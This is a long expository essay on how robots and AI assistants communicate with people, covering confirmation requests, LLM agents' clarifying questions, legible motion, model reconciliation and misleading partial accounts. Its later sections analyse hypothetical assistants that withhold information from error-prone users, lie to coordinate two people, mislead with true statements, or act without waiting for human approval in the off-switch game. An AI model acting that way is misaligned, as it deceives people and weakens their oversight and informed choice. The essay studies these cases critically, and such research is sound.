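| Confirmations | Average number of steps | Robot does the wrong thing | C |
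|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.1% | 0.958 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.02% | 0.941 |

The robot does best to ask for confirmation once. The first confirmation prevents almost 90% of errors and adds about a step and a half. The second prevents an error only about one time in a hundred and adds 1.7 steps, with a loss of about 1% per step.

Under the formula in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the robot would ask twice in the same situation. That formula discounts the rounds that fail but not the one that succeeds, so confirming adds no discount when the person gets everything right the first time. The resulting values are 0.900, 0.984 and 0.988 for zero, one and two confirmations. The 2026 formula discounts every step, as the definition of C requires, and is the better guide.

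The best number of confirmations depends on how patient and how careful the person is. If γ is 0.999, so that each step of delay loses only a tenth as much value as at 0.99, the robot should ask twice. If γ is 0.99 and the person makes a mistake only 1% of the time, the robot should act without asking, although asking once is almost as good. As the error rate rises, the best number of questions increases and then falls. The robot should ask twice at 30% but only once at 48%, because the person so often fails to confirm a correct order.

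Heitzig and Potham assume in their calculation that each mistake is independent of the last. That is reasonable for a slip of the finger. But someone who has misread a label will probably confirm the wrong order too, so asking only delays them. A robot can guard against such mistakes by describing what it is about to do, as in "I will lock the back door now", so that the person can see the error.

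The formula also leaves out what happens afterwards. Heitzig and Potham point out that obeying an irreversible order takes away the person's chance to change their mind, so a robot whose objective includes the person's later power has a further reason to delay. A designer could therefore have the robot ask for confirmation when told to throw something away but act immediately when told to switch on a lamp.

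### Software agents with incomplete instructions

A robot can also ask a question to find out which message would be useful. The person in the earlier example has three open goals. One message would raise their chance of achieving the first from 0.5 to 0.9, and another would raise their chance of achieving each of the other two from 0.5 to 0.7. If the person is equally likely to want any of the three, either message gives them an average chance of 0.63. If the robot first asks what they want and then sends the right message, the average rises to 0.77. The question is worth asking if this gain outweighs the burden of the extra exchange.

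Software agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on a computer, face this choice when their instructions leave something out. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, tested such agents on software repair, travel planning, customer service and using websites. Each agent received a vague version of its task and could question a simulated user, another language model with one of four personalities, which had the full version. The simulated user revealed only what was needed to answer each question and labelled how sensitive each answer was. The burden on the user in this study is therefore measured by privacy and the number of questions, and no real person's time or attention was involved.

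In the software-repair tasks, the researchers compared agents that had to ask for missing details with agents that received the full description at the start, and scored both on how well they completed the repairs.

| Agent | Tasks in which it asked at least one question | Score when it had to ask | Score with the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 0.135 | 0.387 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 99% | 0.135 | 0.317 |
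| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 0.031 | 0.329 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 0.035 | 0.285 |

The full description raised the scores by a factor of 2.3 to 10.6. The agents usually asked something, but their questions did not recover enough of the information they needed. A user who answers only the exact question is of little help to an agent that doesn't know what is missing. More capable agents might ask better questions, so the gap may be smaller for the best current systems.

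The results also depended on who answered the agents' questions. In another test, a cooperative planning program with access to the full task answered them. Seed-OSS-36B then scored 0.298, nearly as much as with the full description, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.196. The planner also offered general guidance, which may explain part of the improvement. An agent deciding whether to ask still needs to estimate how useful the answer will be. CommPlan's response model provides a simple form of this estimate.

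Ma and colleagues mainly studied how agents should ask questions. An agent could ask in text, make a form for the user to fill in, or choose between the two each time. Text questions led to better task results than forms in 9 of 14 agent-user pairings, while forms usually suited the user's preferences better. Agents that could use both had the best task results in 8 of the 14 pairings.

The researchers then had a language model use records of earlier attempts to rewrite the agents' instructions about when to use each method. They tried this in nine pairings where having both methods had not worked best. In all nine, the new instructions matched or beat every alternative on task success. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on software repair, for example, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.214. But its score for limiting communication burden fell from 0.089 to 0.076, and there was a similar drop in one other pairing.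 The procedure kept a change only if it improved task success, so it did not screen out questions that burdened the user more than they helped.

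## Changing the plan so that it is easier to explain

CommPlan planned its movements and messages together, but most of the other robots described so far chose a policy first and then worked out what to say about it. A robot can also choose a policy partly because people will find it easy to predict. Such a policy may be slightly worse for someone who understands everything the robot does, but better for someone who has heard only a sentence or two about the policy.

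### Choosing the policy and the message together

To make this choice, the robot scores every combination of a policy π and a message m:

$$\text{score}(\pi,m)=C(g\mid\pi,b_m)-\text{cost}(m)$$

Here b_m is what the person believes about the policy after hearing m, and cost(m) is the burden of the message, converted into the same unit as C. If the person might have any of several goals, the robot uses human power instead of C and measures cost(m) in bits.

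Suppose the robot leaves the workshop key somewhere for the person every morning. Under its flexible plan, it uses whichever of five places best suits its other chores, and the key is there in time on 95% of mornings. Under its simple plan, it always uses the hook in the hall. The robot sometimes has to walk a long way to get there, so the key is there in time on only 90% of mornings. The person has time to look in only one place, and the robot is out of earshot when the person looks, so it has to explain its plan in advance.

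One sentence is enough to explain the simple plan. Explaining the flexible plan fully takes 20 sentences, while a one-sentence summary of it lets the person pick the right place 60% of the time. Each sentence carries a penalty of 0.01, and the person remembers what they hear.

| Plan and message | C | Score if used once | Score per morning over 30 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, one sentence | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
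| Flexible plan, one sentence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Flexible plan, 20 sentences | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The simple plan is better if the person needs the key only once. A robot that chose its policy before considering how to explain it would pick the flexible plan, because 0.95 is more than 0.90, and could then score no higher than 0.75. If the person needs the key every morning for a month, the flexible plan is better, because the penalty for its long explanation is spread over 30 mornings. It overtakes the simple plan on the fourth morning.

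The simple plan can also be the worse choice on the first morning if it fails often enough. If the key reached the hook in time on only 70% of mornings, the simple plan would score 0.69, and the robot would do better to give the long explanation.

### Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour

A plan that is easy to foresee in one sense may be hard to foresee in another. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two such senses in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. *Predictable* motion matches what a person expects once they know the robot's goal. *Legible* motion lets a person who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

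Someone who knows the robot is going to fetch a cup will usually expect it to reach straight for the cup. But if a bowl stands next to the cup, a hand moving straight towards the cup could be heading for either one for most of the way. A hand that swings out on the cup's side makes the goal clear sooner, though its path is longer than people would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to how people write clearly when others have to read their handwriting but fall back on habit in a diary.

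Their model of the observer uses Bayes' rule. The observer expects efficient movement, so a goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way to it. If the only cost is distance, and the observer considers only the shortest way to finish the journey, the model becomes

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{path so far})\;\propto\;P(\text{goal})\,e^{-\text{detour}}$$

Suppose the robot may be going for the key or the kettle, which are equally likely and both six metres away. After three metres on the straight line to the key, it is 3 metres from the key and 3.5 from the kettle. This path is direct for the key but a detour of half a metre for the kettle, so the person watching gives the key a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. If the robot instead veers away from the kettle, it may be 3.5 metres from the key and 4.6 from the kettle after three metres. The detours are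 then 0.5 and 1.6 metres, and the probability of the key is 75%. By walking an extra half metre, the robot has made its goal clearer to the person without speaking.

Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict. People with no experience of the robots judged the motion of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa then used a program to exaggerate a robot's movements to make them more legible, and limited how far they could stray from what people expected. People recognised the goal significantly better when the motion stayed within the limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. A robot that communicates through a detour therefore can't keep making its message clearer by lengthening the detour.

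These tests measured what people understood. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, went further by having people do a physical task with a robot. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved task performance, trust and comfort, which is closer to showing a gain in goal attainment.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats *explicable* behaviour as a separate category. A plan is explicable if it is the best or close to the best according to the person's own model of the robot and its surroundings. If two routes round the kitchen table are equally short, either is explicable, but the person can't predict which one the robot will take. A very good plan can also be inexplicable. For example, a robot that goes out into the rain to fetch a key from the next room looks broken to anyone who doesn't know that the connecting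 door has jammed.

Legible behaviour helps the person in the hall if they don't know whether the robot is fetching the key. Predictable behaviour helps if they know about the key and need to know when and where it will arrive. Explicable behaviour mainly keeps them from concluding that something has gone wrong.

### The fewest corrections that make a plan look sensible

When the robot's best plan is inexplicable, the robot can correct the person's model of the task until the plan makes sense, which is called *model reconciliation*. The robot compares its own model with the person's and looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the person's model too.

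Suppose the robot has to bring the key from the kitchen to the workshop by one of three routes. The hall takes 8 minutes because it is cluttered, but the person thinks it takes 2. The garden takes 4 minutes, but the person thinks its gate is locked. The street takes 5 minutes, and the person knows this. The person also wrongly believes that the cellar light works.

The robot's best route is through the garden. If the robot says only that the gate is open, the person still thinks the hall is faster. If it says only that the hall is cluttered, the person expects it to take the street. If it says both, the garden becomes the best route in the person's model. The smallest explanation therefore contains these two corrections and leaves out the cellar light, which doesn't affect the route.

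The robot could also change its route so that it has less to explain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and the corrections together by minimising

$$|E|+\alpha\times(\text{cost of the plan}-\text{cost of the best plan})$$

where |E| is the number of corrections. The designer sets α, which here is the number of corrections the robot would make to save one minute.

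| Route | Corrections | Extra minutes | Total | Chosen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 4 | 4α | α is below 1/3 |
| Street | 1 | 1 | 1 + α | α is between 1/3 and 1 |
| Garden | 2 | 0 | 2 | α is above 1 |

The street is a compromise that a robot would miss if it first chose the garden and then looked for the shortest explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the same choice with a rescue robot in a damaged building, whose human commander has a map from before the disaster. The robot can take its best route and explain three changes to the map, or explain one change and clear some rubble along a higher-cost route. On the maps they later used in an experiment, the best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that needed no explanation had an average cost of 16. These averages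 cover different sets of maps, so the comparison is rough, but avoiding explanation altogether clearly led to much higher plan costs.

The search is also slow, because the robot has to solve a new planning problem for each version of the person's model it considers. With two differences between the models, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds on six test problems. With ten differences, it took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes.

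A more basic weakness is that the formula leaves out what the person is trying to do. Suppose the courier comes in six minutes. If the robot takes the hall, the person sees it set off as they expected, waits for a key they think is two minutes away, and misses the courier. Under the formula, this plan needs no explanation. A robot that used C instead would rule out the hall. It would also recognize that it is more important for the person to know when the key will arrive than why the robot chose the garden.

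### How people give and use corrections

Chakraborti tested these ideas with people in two studies, both using maps like the commander's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes the first, in which 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map to justify 12 routes. People with no limit on what they could say mostly corrected every difference, including those irrelevant to the route. People who had to use as little information as possible mostly found the smallest sufficient set. The algorithm's short explanations therefore resemble the ones people give when they have to be brief, but not the ones they give otherwise.

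In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best possible. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly afterwards, so people can use a list of corrections to evaluate a plan.

But people often didn't ask for explanations when the theory predicted they would, and sometimes asked when it predicted they wouldn't. When the route was already the best one on their own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. When it wasn't, about 40% of the time they didn't ask for one. The theory assumes that people can find the best route in their own model, and many evidently couldn't, or didn't try. A robot therefore can't assume that the best plan in someone's model will look sensible to them,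 or that a person who asks nothing has understood.

The compromise plans needed shorter explanations, but people asked for them about as often as for explanations of the robot's best plans, because both kinds of plan looked wrong on the old map. People also seemed to divide into those who usually asked and those who seldom did, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggested that a robot should learn α separately for each person. Neither study had people plan anything around the robot's route.

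### Turning a strategy into a flowchart

A robot could also simplify its whole policy until it fits on a page. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) measured how much worse a strategy performs when it is simplified this way, and how well people can use the result. They had a computer work out the best strategy for a game, turned it into a flowchart and gave the flowchart to people. Because people used the flowchart to choose their own actions, the experiments don't show whether they could plan around a robot that followed it.

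In the game, a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths and collects the rewards along the way, some of which are negative. The rewards are hidden, and the player loses a point for each one they look at. The best strategy specifies whether to stop looking or which reward to look at next for each of more than 16 million states of knowledge.

The researchers' program, AI-Interpret, starts from 64 recorded runs of the best strategy. It describes each decision by a list of true-or-false features, such as whether the reward is at the top of the tree, and sorts similar decisions into groups. It then looks for a short logical rule that reproduces the decisions and earns at least 70% of the original strategy's score. If it finds none, it drops the group that is hardest to describe and tries again. The researchers translated the final rules into plain questions by hand.

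They tested three versions of the game, which differed in where the largest gains and losses were. The scores for people are medians.

| Largest gains and losses | Best strategy | Flowchart followed exactly | People without flowchart | People with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the path | 39.97 | 39.17 | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| At the start of the path | 30.14 | 28.47 | 22.85 | 24.45 |
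| The same size throughout | 9.33 | 7.03 | 4.00 | 6.20 |

In the first version, the simplification lost only 2% of the score, because a single rule captured nearly all of the strategy: look at the rewards at the end until you find the highest possible one, then stop. It lost 6% in the second version and 25% in the third, where the best strategy was more complicated. Even in the third version, people did much better with the flowchart than without it. The improvement in the second version was not statistically significant, probably because most people look at the nearest rewards first even without the flowchart.

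The comparison is flawed because people with the flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. The experiments therefore show that people can follow a flowchart and benefit from it, but not that they would choose to.

*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) fixes this and improves the form of the description. To use the earlier flowcharts, people had to think of a possible step and then check whether the flowchart allowed it. In a task where 42 people clicked on coloured circles, 85.2% of clicks were consistent with the strategy when it was described in step-by-step instructions, compared with 68.8% when it was shown as a flowchart. People took 21 seconds per round with the instructions and 32 with the flowchart.

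The researchers then wrote a program that turns the logical rules into instructions, and tested it on two more realistic tasks with 109 people. Everyone earned a bonus for good results, and those given advice could ignore it. For choosing a mortgage, the advice was to look at the interest rates for the most distant years first. People who received it chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who didn't. For planning a road trip, the advice was to check hotel prices at the possible final stops first, and it raised the average score from 237.4 to 276.3.

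In the road-trip task, people benefited from the advice even though only about half of what they looked up was consistent with it. But in both tasks the most distant consequences mattered most, and the researchers had tested several wordings beforehand and kept the one people followed best. They acknowledge that some strategies may be too complex for any verbal description to approximate well, which the counting argument about policy tables also supports.

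A household robot using step-by-step wording would describe its morning in order, for example "I unlock the back door, then look for the key until I find it, then bring it to the hall". The robot can make this description exactly true by adopting the simplified policy, but it then loses any advantage the original policy had in particular states.

### When the loss is worth bearing

People build robots to do things they couldn't easily work out or do themselves, so a robot that limits itself to what people expect may waste its abilities. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of an upgraded Mars rover that can carry all its samples at once, watched by a Martian who knows only the old model. Once it reaches the right spot, the rover needs only one action to take a photograph. To do what the Martian expects, it has to collect, report and discard samples first, which adds five actions and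 makes the upgrade useless.

How much of its advantage a robot should give up depends on how much the person loses by misunderstanding it. Suppose people always understand the simple plan and understand the best plan with probability u. Let C_lost be their chance of success when they misunderstand the best plan. If k is the cost of explaining each plan and the person uses the explanation n times, the simple plan is better when

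$$C_{\text{best}}-C_{\text{simple}}\;<\;(1-u)(C_{\text{best}}-C_{\text{lost}})+\frac{k_{\text{best}}-k_{\text{simple}}}{n}$$

The left side is the loss from simplifying. The first term on the right is the loss from misunderstanding, and the second is the saving in explanation each time. When the key is in one of five places and the summary is one sentence, the loss from simplifying is 0.05 and the loss from misunderstanding is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the robot should use the hook in the hall.

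If the person does just as well without understanding the best plan, C_lost equals C_best and there is no loss from misunderstanding. For example, a robot that turns off a forgotten stove in some clever way has no reason to do it more simply. If the plan people expect is dangerous for a reason they don't know about, the loss on the left side is large, so the robot should explain the danger instead of simplifying its plan.

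A robot that doesn't guess the person's goal has to count the loss for every goal on its list. Suppose the walk to the hall also delays lunch, so that the chance of lunch by noon is 0.9 under the flexible plan and 0.5 under the simple one. Being in the hall is a third goal, which the person has already met. If the robot can say one sentence and ζ is 2, the terms for the hall, the key and lunch add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.25 = 2.06 under the simple plan and 1 + 0.32 + 0.81 = 2.13 under the flexible plan. The flexible plan now has the higher sum, although it makes the key much harder to find.

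Sometimes the robot has to accept the loss only for a while. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot with newly installed skills could explain and use a few of them at a time, and otherwise keep behaving as people expect. As n grows, the effort of each explanation is spread over more uses, so a robot that stays in one home for years has less reason over time to keep to the simple plan.

The robot can often avoid most of the loss by simplifying only the behaviour that people plan around, such as when and where the key arrives. A fixed time and place still limit the robot, so if keeping to them would block other goals, it may do better to explain a more flexible arrangement.

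## What a partial account can get wrong

Unless a robot's policy is very simple, the robot can describe only part of it, and people have to guess the rest. They can guess wrong even if everything the robot says is true. For example, someone who hears that the robot stops for people in the hall may assume it also stops for them in the kitchen.

### True statements that mislead

*Truth and Deception* (2026) distinguishes lying from deceiving. A false statement doesn't deceive a rational listener who can predict its bias, while a true one can deceive a listener who expects exaggeration and corrects for it. The law also makes this distinction, since perjury can depend on literal falsehood, while other laws recognise that people can mislead by omission or selective emphasis. *JANUS* (2026), a study of misleading but factual communication by language models, lists subtler influences from earlier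 research, such as the order of arguments and the precision of numbers.

Suppose a person wants to carry a tray either through the hall to the front door or through the kitchen to the garden. Whichever room they go through, the robot is in the way. They can cross in front of it, which works only if the robot stops, or wait for it to pass, which gives a 0.7 probability of delivering the tray in time. They know that of every 20 robots of this kind, nine stop for people in both rooms, one stops only in the hall, and ten stop in neither. Their robot stops only in the hall.

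If the robot says nothing, the person estimates a 0.5 chance that it will stop for them in the hall and a 0.45 chance in the kitchen, so they wait in both. If it says, "I stop for people in the hall," the estimate for the kitchen rises to 0.9, because ten of the 20 robots could truthfully say this and nine of those also stop in the kitchen. The person then crosses the kitchen and collides with the robot, which is the one of the ten that doesn't stop there. The table includes a third goal, staying put, which the person has already met.

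| What the robot says | C for the front door | C for the garden | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 bits |
| "I stop for people in the hall" | 1 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| "I stop for people in the hall but not in the kitchen" | 1 | 0.7 | 1.32 bits |

If the person wants to reach the garden, the short sentence leaves them much worse off than silence would. But a robot with no time for the longer sentence would still say the short one, because the gain at the front door slightly outweighs the loss at the garden. This can happen even if the robot is limited to true statements.

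The person acts rationally on a false belief. Proposition 9 avoids this problem by assuming that the robot commits to a complete policy, which leaves nothing to guess. A true partial statement still helps a rational person on average. If all 20 robots announced whether they stop in the hall, people would get their trays to the garden 80% of the time instead of 70%, but the person with the exceptional robot would be worse off.

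They could avoid the mistake by asking themselves why the robot mentioned only the hall. A robot that stopped everywhere could have used the shorter sentence "I stop for people". Someone who knows that the robot always makes the broadest true statement it can would conclude that it doesn't stop in the kitchen. But many people don't reason this far. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments suggesting that players who can't coordinate beforehand usually reason only one or two steps into each other's thinking.

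People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a partial account is complete. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes experiments in which a teacher showed children one function of a toy that had several. These children focused almost entirely on that function, while children who had seen no demonstration were more likely to discover the others. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* concludes that teaching need not have this effect. If adults react to robots in the same way, someone told that the robot can fetch the workshop key may never learn that it can also unlock the side entrance.

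### Saying what is missing

The robot could add a general warning, such as "this tells you nothing about other rooms". If the warning makes people wait in the kitchen, as they would have without any message, the owner of the exceptional robot keeps their 0.7 chance of reaching the garden. But if all ten robots that stop in the hall give this warning, nine people wait for a robot that would have stopped for them. The average chance across the ten homes is 0.7 with the warning and 0.9 without it.

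Naming the exception works better. If nine robots say "I stop for people" and the tenth says "I stop for people in the hall but not in the kitchen", the average is 0.97, and only one robot needs the longer sentence. However, people will then assume that a robot that names no exception has none, so the robot has to check before it speaks. A robot with tens of thousands of exceptions can't name them all, but it can look for the ones that would change somebody's plan and name only those.

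The wording can also discourage people from reading too much into an example. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children copy pointless steps more faithfully when an adult introduces them with "this is how we do it" than with "this is how she always does it". A robot could say "this is one of the things I can do", and those few extra words may encourage people to look for others.

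### Whose goals the message serves

A limited message leaves some goals without help, even if nobody misunderstands it. Suppose a robot has time for four sentences a day, and each raises the chance of reaching one goal from 0.5 to 0.9. On 96 days in 100, someone in the house has one of four equally common goals, and on the other four, they have a fifth. If the robot covers the four common goals, the average chance of success is 0.88. If it replaces one of them with the fifth, the average falls to 0.80. A robot that weights goals by how often people have them will therefore leave out the fifth every day.

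Giving all goals equal weight removes this bias towards common goals, but the reliability preference ζ still favours goals that are already likely. When ζ is 2, raising a chance from 0.8 to 1 adds three times as much to the sum as raising it from 0.2 to 0.4.

Between people, the formula that Heitzig and Potham use does the reverse. It combines the power of everyone in the house into one figure:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi\,\text{power}_h}$$

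The sum runs over all people h, and ξ sets how much extra weight it gives to those with little power. Suppose Ann can rely on eight goals, which is 3 bits, and Ben, who uses a wheelchair, can rely on two, which is 1 bit. The robot has time to announce either when the car will be ready, which would raise Ann's total to 16 goals, or when the ramp will be clear, which would raise Ben's to three.

| Announcement | Ann | Ben | Plain total | P with ξ = 1 |
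|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 bits |
| The car | 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits | 0.83 bits |
| The ramp | 3 bits | 1.58 bits | 4.58 bits | 1.13 bits |

A robot that maximised the plain total would announce the car, but one that maximises P announces the ramp. No message that helps only Ann could score as high as the ramp, because P would stay below 1 bit however powerful she became. The robot would choose the car only if the designer set ξ below about 0.35.

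Heitzig and Potham originally set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If an announcement misled Ben and cut his power from 1 bit to zero, no gain for Ann could make up for it. This protection weakens with more people. In a house of three where everyone has 1 bit, the robot would accept Ben's loss if the announcement raised the other two above 2 bits each. With ξ at 2, no gains for up to three others who start with 1 bit each could make up for Ben's loss.

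### More messages and less deference

A robot can also respond to limited communication by leaving fewer decisions to the person. Garber and colleagues study this with a version of the *off-switch game*, in which an assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or let the person decide. The assistant and the person receive the same payoff. In the original game, from 2017, the person knew everything the assistant knew, so the assistant lost nothing by letting the person decide. In the new version, each may know something the other doesn't.

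In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the person knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old version, for a payoff of -5, while old code fails on the new version, for a payoff of -1. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person refuses on the old version because the code might crash it, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

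Garber and colleagues then let the assistant send one message from a fixed list before anyone acts. A longer list never lowers the best average payoff, because the assistant and the person can ignore the extra messages. If the list has a message for everything the assistant might observe, the assistant can report what it sees and leave every decision to the person. If the list is slightly too short, however, the assistant may wait less often than it would with no useful messages.

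The proof uses an abstract example, but its numbers also fit a story about washing floors. A robot has one of three cleaning fluids, and only the robot knows which. The person knows which of four equally likely kinds of floor is in the room. Fluids 1 and 2 are strong, and the robot has each on 10% of days. On the other 80%, it has fluid 3, which is soapy water. Each entry below is the payoff from washing the floor, multiplied by the fraction of days the robot has that fluid. Leaving the floor unwashed has a payoff of zero.

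| Floor | Fluid 1 | Fluid 2 | Soapy water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A policy's average payoff is the sum of the entries for every case in which the robot washes the floor, divided by four.

If the list has only one message, the person learns nothing from it. When the robot waits, the person sees the floor but doesn't know the fluid. The rows for the first three floors add up to −6, −6 and −18.5, so the person allows washing only on floor 4, for an average of 30/4 = 7.5. The robot could instead use soapy water without asking and wait with the strong fluids, but that averages only 29.5/4, or about 7.4, so it always waits.

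A robot with two messages does best by using them to name the strong fluids, because confusing those is the worst mistake. The person then allows fluid 1 on floors 1 and 4, and fluid 2 on floors 2 and 4, which adds 15 for each fluid. No message is left for soapy water, so the robot uses it on every floor without asking, which adds 9.5 and brings the total to 39.5. If the robot always waited for permission, soapy water would have to share a message with a strong fluid, and the total would be at most 39.

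| Messages on the list | Best policy | How often the robot waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always wait | 100% | 7.5 |
| 2 | Name the strong fluids and use soapy water without asking | 20% | 9.9 |
| 3 | Name the fluid and always wait | 100% | 10.4 |

The original example uses 1 instead of 1.5 for soapy water on floor 3. Garber and colleagues overlook that this makes the two best policies for two messages tie at 39. Changing the figure to 1.5 breaks the tie, so their conclusion holds. It also holds no matter how rare the strong fluids are, so one extra message can turn a robot that always waits into one that almost never waits.

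Garber and colleagues argue that the person may have grounds for complaint even though the payoff rises with each message, because payoff formulas seldom capture everything people want. If the smell of soapy water gives the person a headache and the formula leaves this out, they can refuse the soapy water only when the robot waits. The model also includes no penalty for asking and has only one round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise, so the example shows only that a designer can't assume more communication will bring more deference.

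### Hiding details from people who make mistakes

In the floor example, the person always chooses correctly given what they know. If the person makes mistakes, an assistant may have a reason to give them less information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the person's aims completely. An assistant *interferes* with observations if it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

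In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a computer command. One setting is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which identifies the better setting and its value, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting. A person with the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average. With β at 1, they choose it 98% of the time and gain 3.93 on average. A person with the manual chooses the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. They gain 3.86 on average, so the assistant does slightly better by showing only the summary.

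A person who never made mistakes would gain 4 with either document. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every finite β there is some situation in which the best assistant has to interfere, even if neither side has private information. Better communication does not remove this incentive, which comes from how the person chooses, but it does remove two others. An assistant may hide options to convey something only it knows, which is unnecessary if it can freely tell the person everything. It may also distort a choice to find out what the person prefers, which is unnecessary if the person can say so. A robot that doesn't try to learn the person's goal lacks this last motive.

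Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value had two parts: the person could see one part for every product, and the assistant could see the other part for two of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four products, which in effect made the choice for the person. As the person became more rational, hiding products wasted more of what the person knew. The argument for short menus is similar, except that here the person may not know that anything is missing.

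Whether the person knows the assistant's policy makes a large difference. In another example, a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and the assistant removes the incompatible versions from the list. Someone who knows this rule learns from the shorter list which versions will work, while someone who doesn't may think the other versions don't exist. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities, so they use the term "interference" rather than "deception".

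A household robot can't rely on this proof, because its policy is too long to tell. But it could tell people its much shorter rule for leaving things out, such as "I mention only what would change your plans". Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could show when they are interfering and let users override the interference. In their example, the assistant would show the summary first, with a link to the manual.

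### False beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another. It would have a reason to do so when accurate beliefs would lead to a bad result for everyone.

Suppose Ann and Ben each want to finish a useful job today. They can move a wardrobe together, which succeeds only if both turn up, or each do a smaller job alone, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Each has turned up on three of the last ten occasions like this, so each puts the chance that the other will come at 0.3 and works alone. If the robot tells both that the other is already on the way, both turn up, and each person's chance of finishing a job rises from 0.6 to 1, although neither was on the way when the robot spoke. The robot might get the same result without saying anything false by mentioning only the three times the other person came.

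As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty to the robot's objective that grows with the difference between what people believe about each other and how the robot's model expects them to behave. This would discourage many lies, but perhaps not this one. After the announcement, Ann and Ben each expect the other to come, and the robot correctly predicts that both will. The difference is zero, so there is no penalty. To catch the lie, the robot would have to compare its statement with what was true when it spoke.

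The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not have prevented the collision in the kitchen. A designer could extend it to beliefs about the robot. The person gave the truth about the kitchen a probability of 0.55 before the announcement about the hall and 0.1 afterwards. Their error, measured as −log₂ of that probability, grew from 0.86 to 3.32 bits. Penalising every error would push the robot to talk about watering the plants, so the penalty should apply only to errors that its own messages make worse.

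Such a penalty would not replace a rule against false statements. In the *Truth and Deception* model, penalties for lying and for deceiving have opposing effects on what a sender says. A higher penalty for deceiving makes messages more informative, but also more predictably biased.

### Whether a better model of the person is enough

One reply to these objections is that the fault is in the robot's model of the person, not in selective communication. This is true when the robot fails to predict a misunderstanding. If it assumes that the person will work out the exception for the kitchen, it values the short sentence about the hall as highly as the long one. If it knows that they won't, it will use the long one whenever it has time. A robot that shows people examples suited to the wrong kind of learner also has a faulty model of them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient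 but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and so lead to "wishful thinking".

Other failures remain even if the model is perfect. A robot with time for only the short sentence will say it even though it correctly predicts the collision. The robot with the cleaning fluids stops asking even when the person reasons flawlessly. An assistant that withholds the manual, or lies about the wardrobe, does so because it predicts people's reactions well. And no model of Ann and Ben can determine ξ, which is a judgement about how much Ben's third option matters compared with Ann's extra eight. But a person who makes mistakes can also do worse after hearing everything, so selective communication is not always to blame.

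A designer therefore needs rules as well as a good model. One possible rule forbids any message that would leave the person less likely to reach even one goal than silence would. In the tray example, this rule would keep the robot quiet unless it had time for the long sentence, and its power score would fall by only about 0.01 bits. The rule might be too strict in a busy household, where almost any announcement could send one person into another's way. The rule also depends on the robot's estimate of what people will do after hearing the message. The robot can check that estimate by asking the person, before they pick up the tray, what they now expect it to do in the kitchen.
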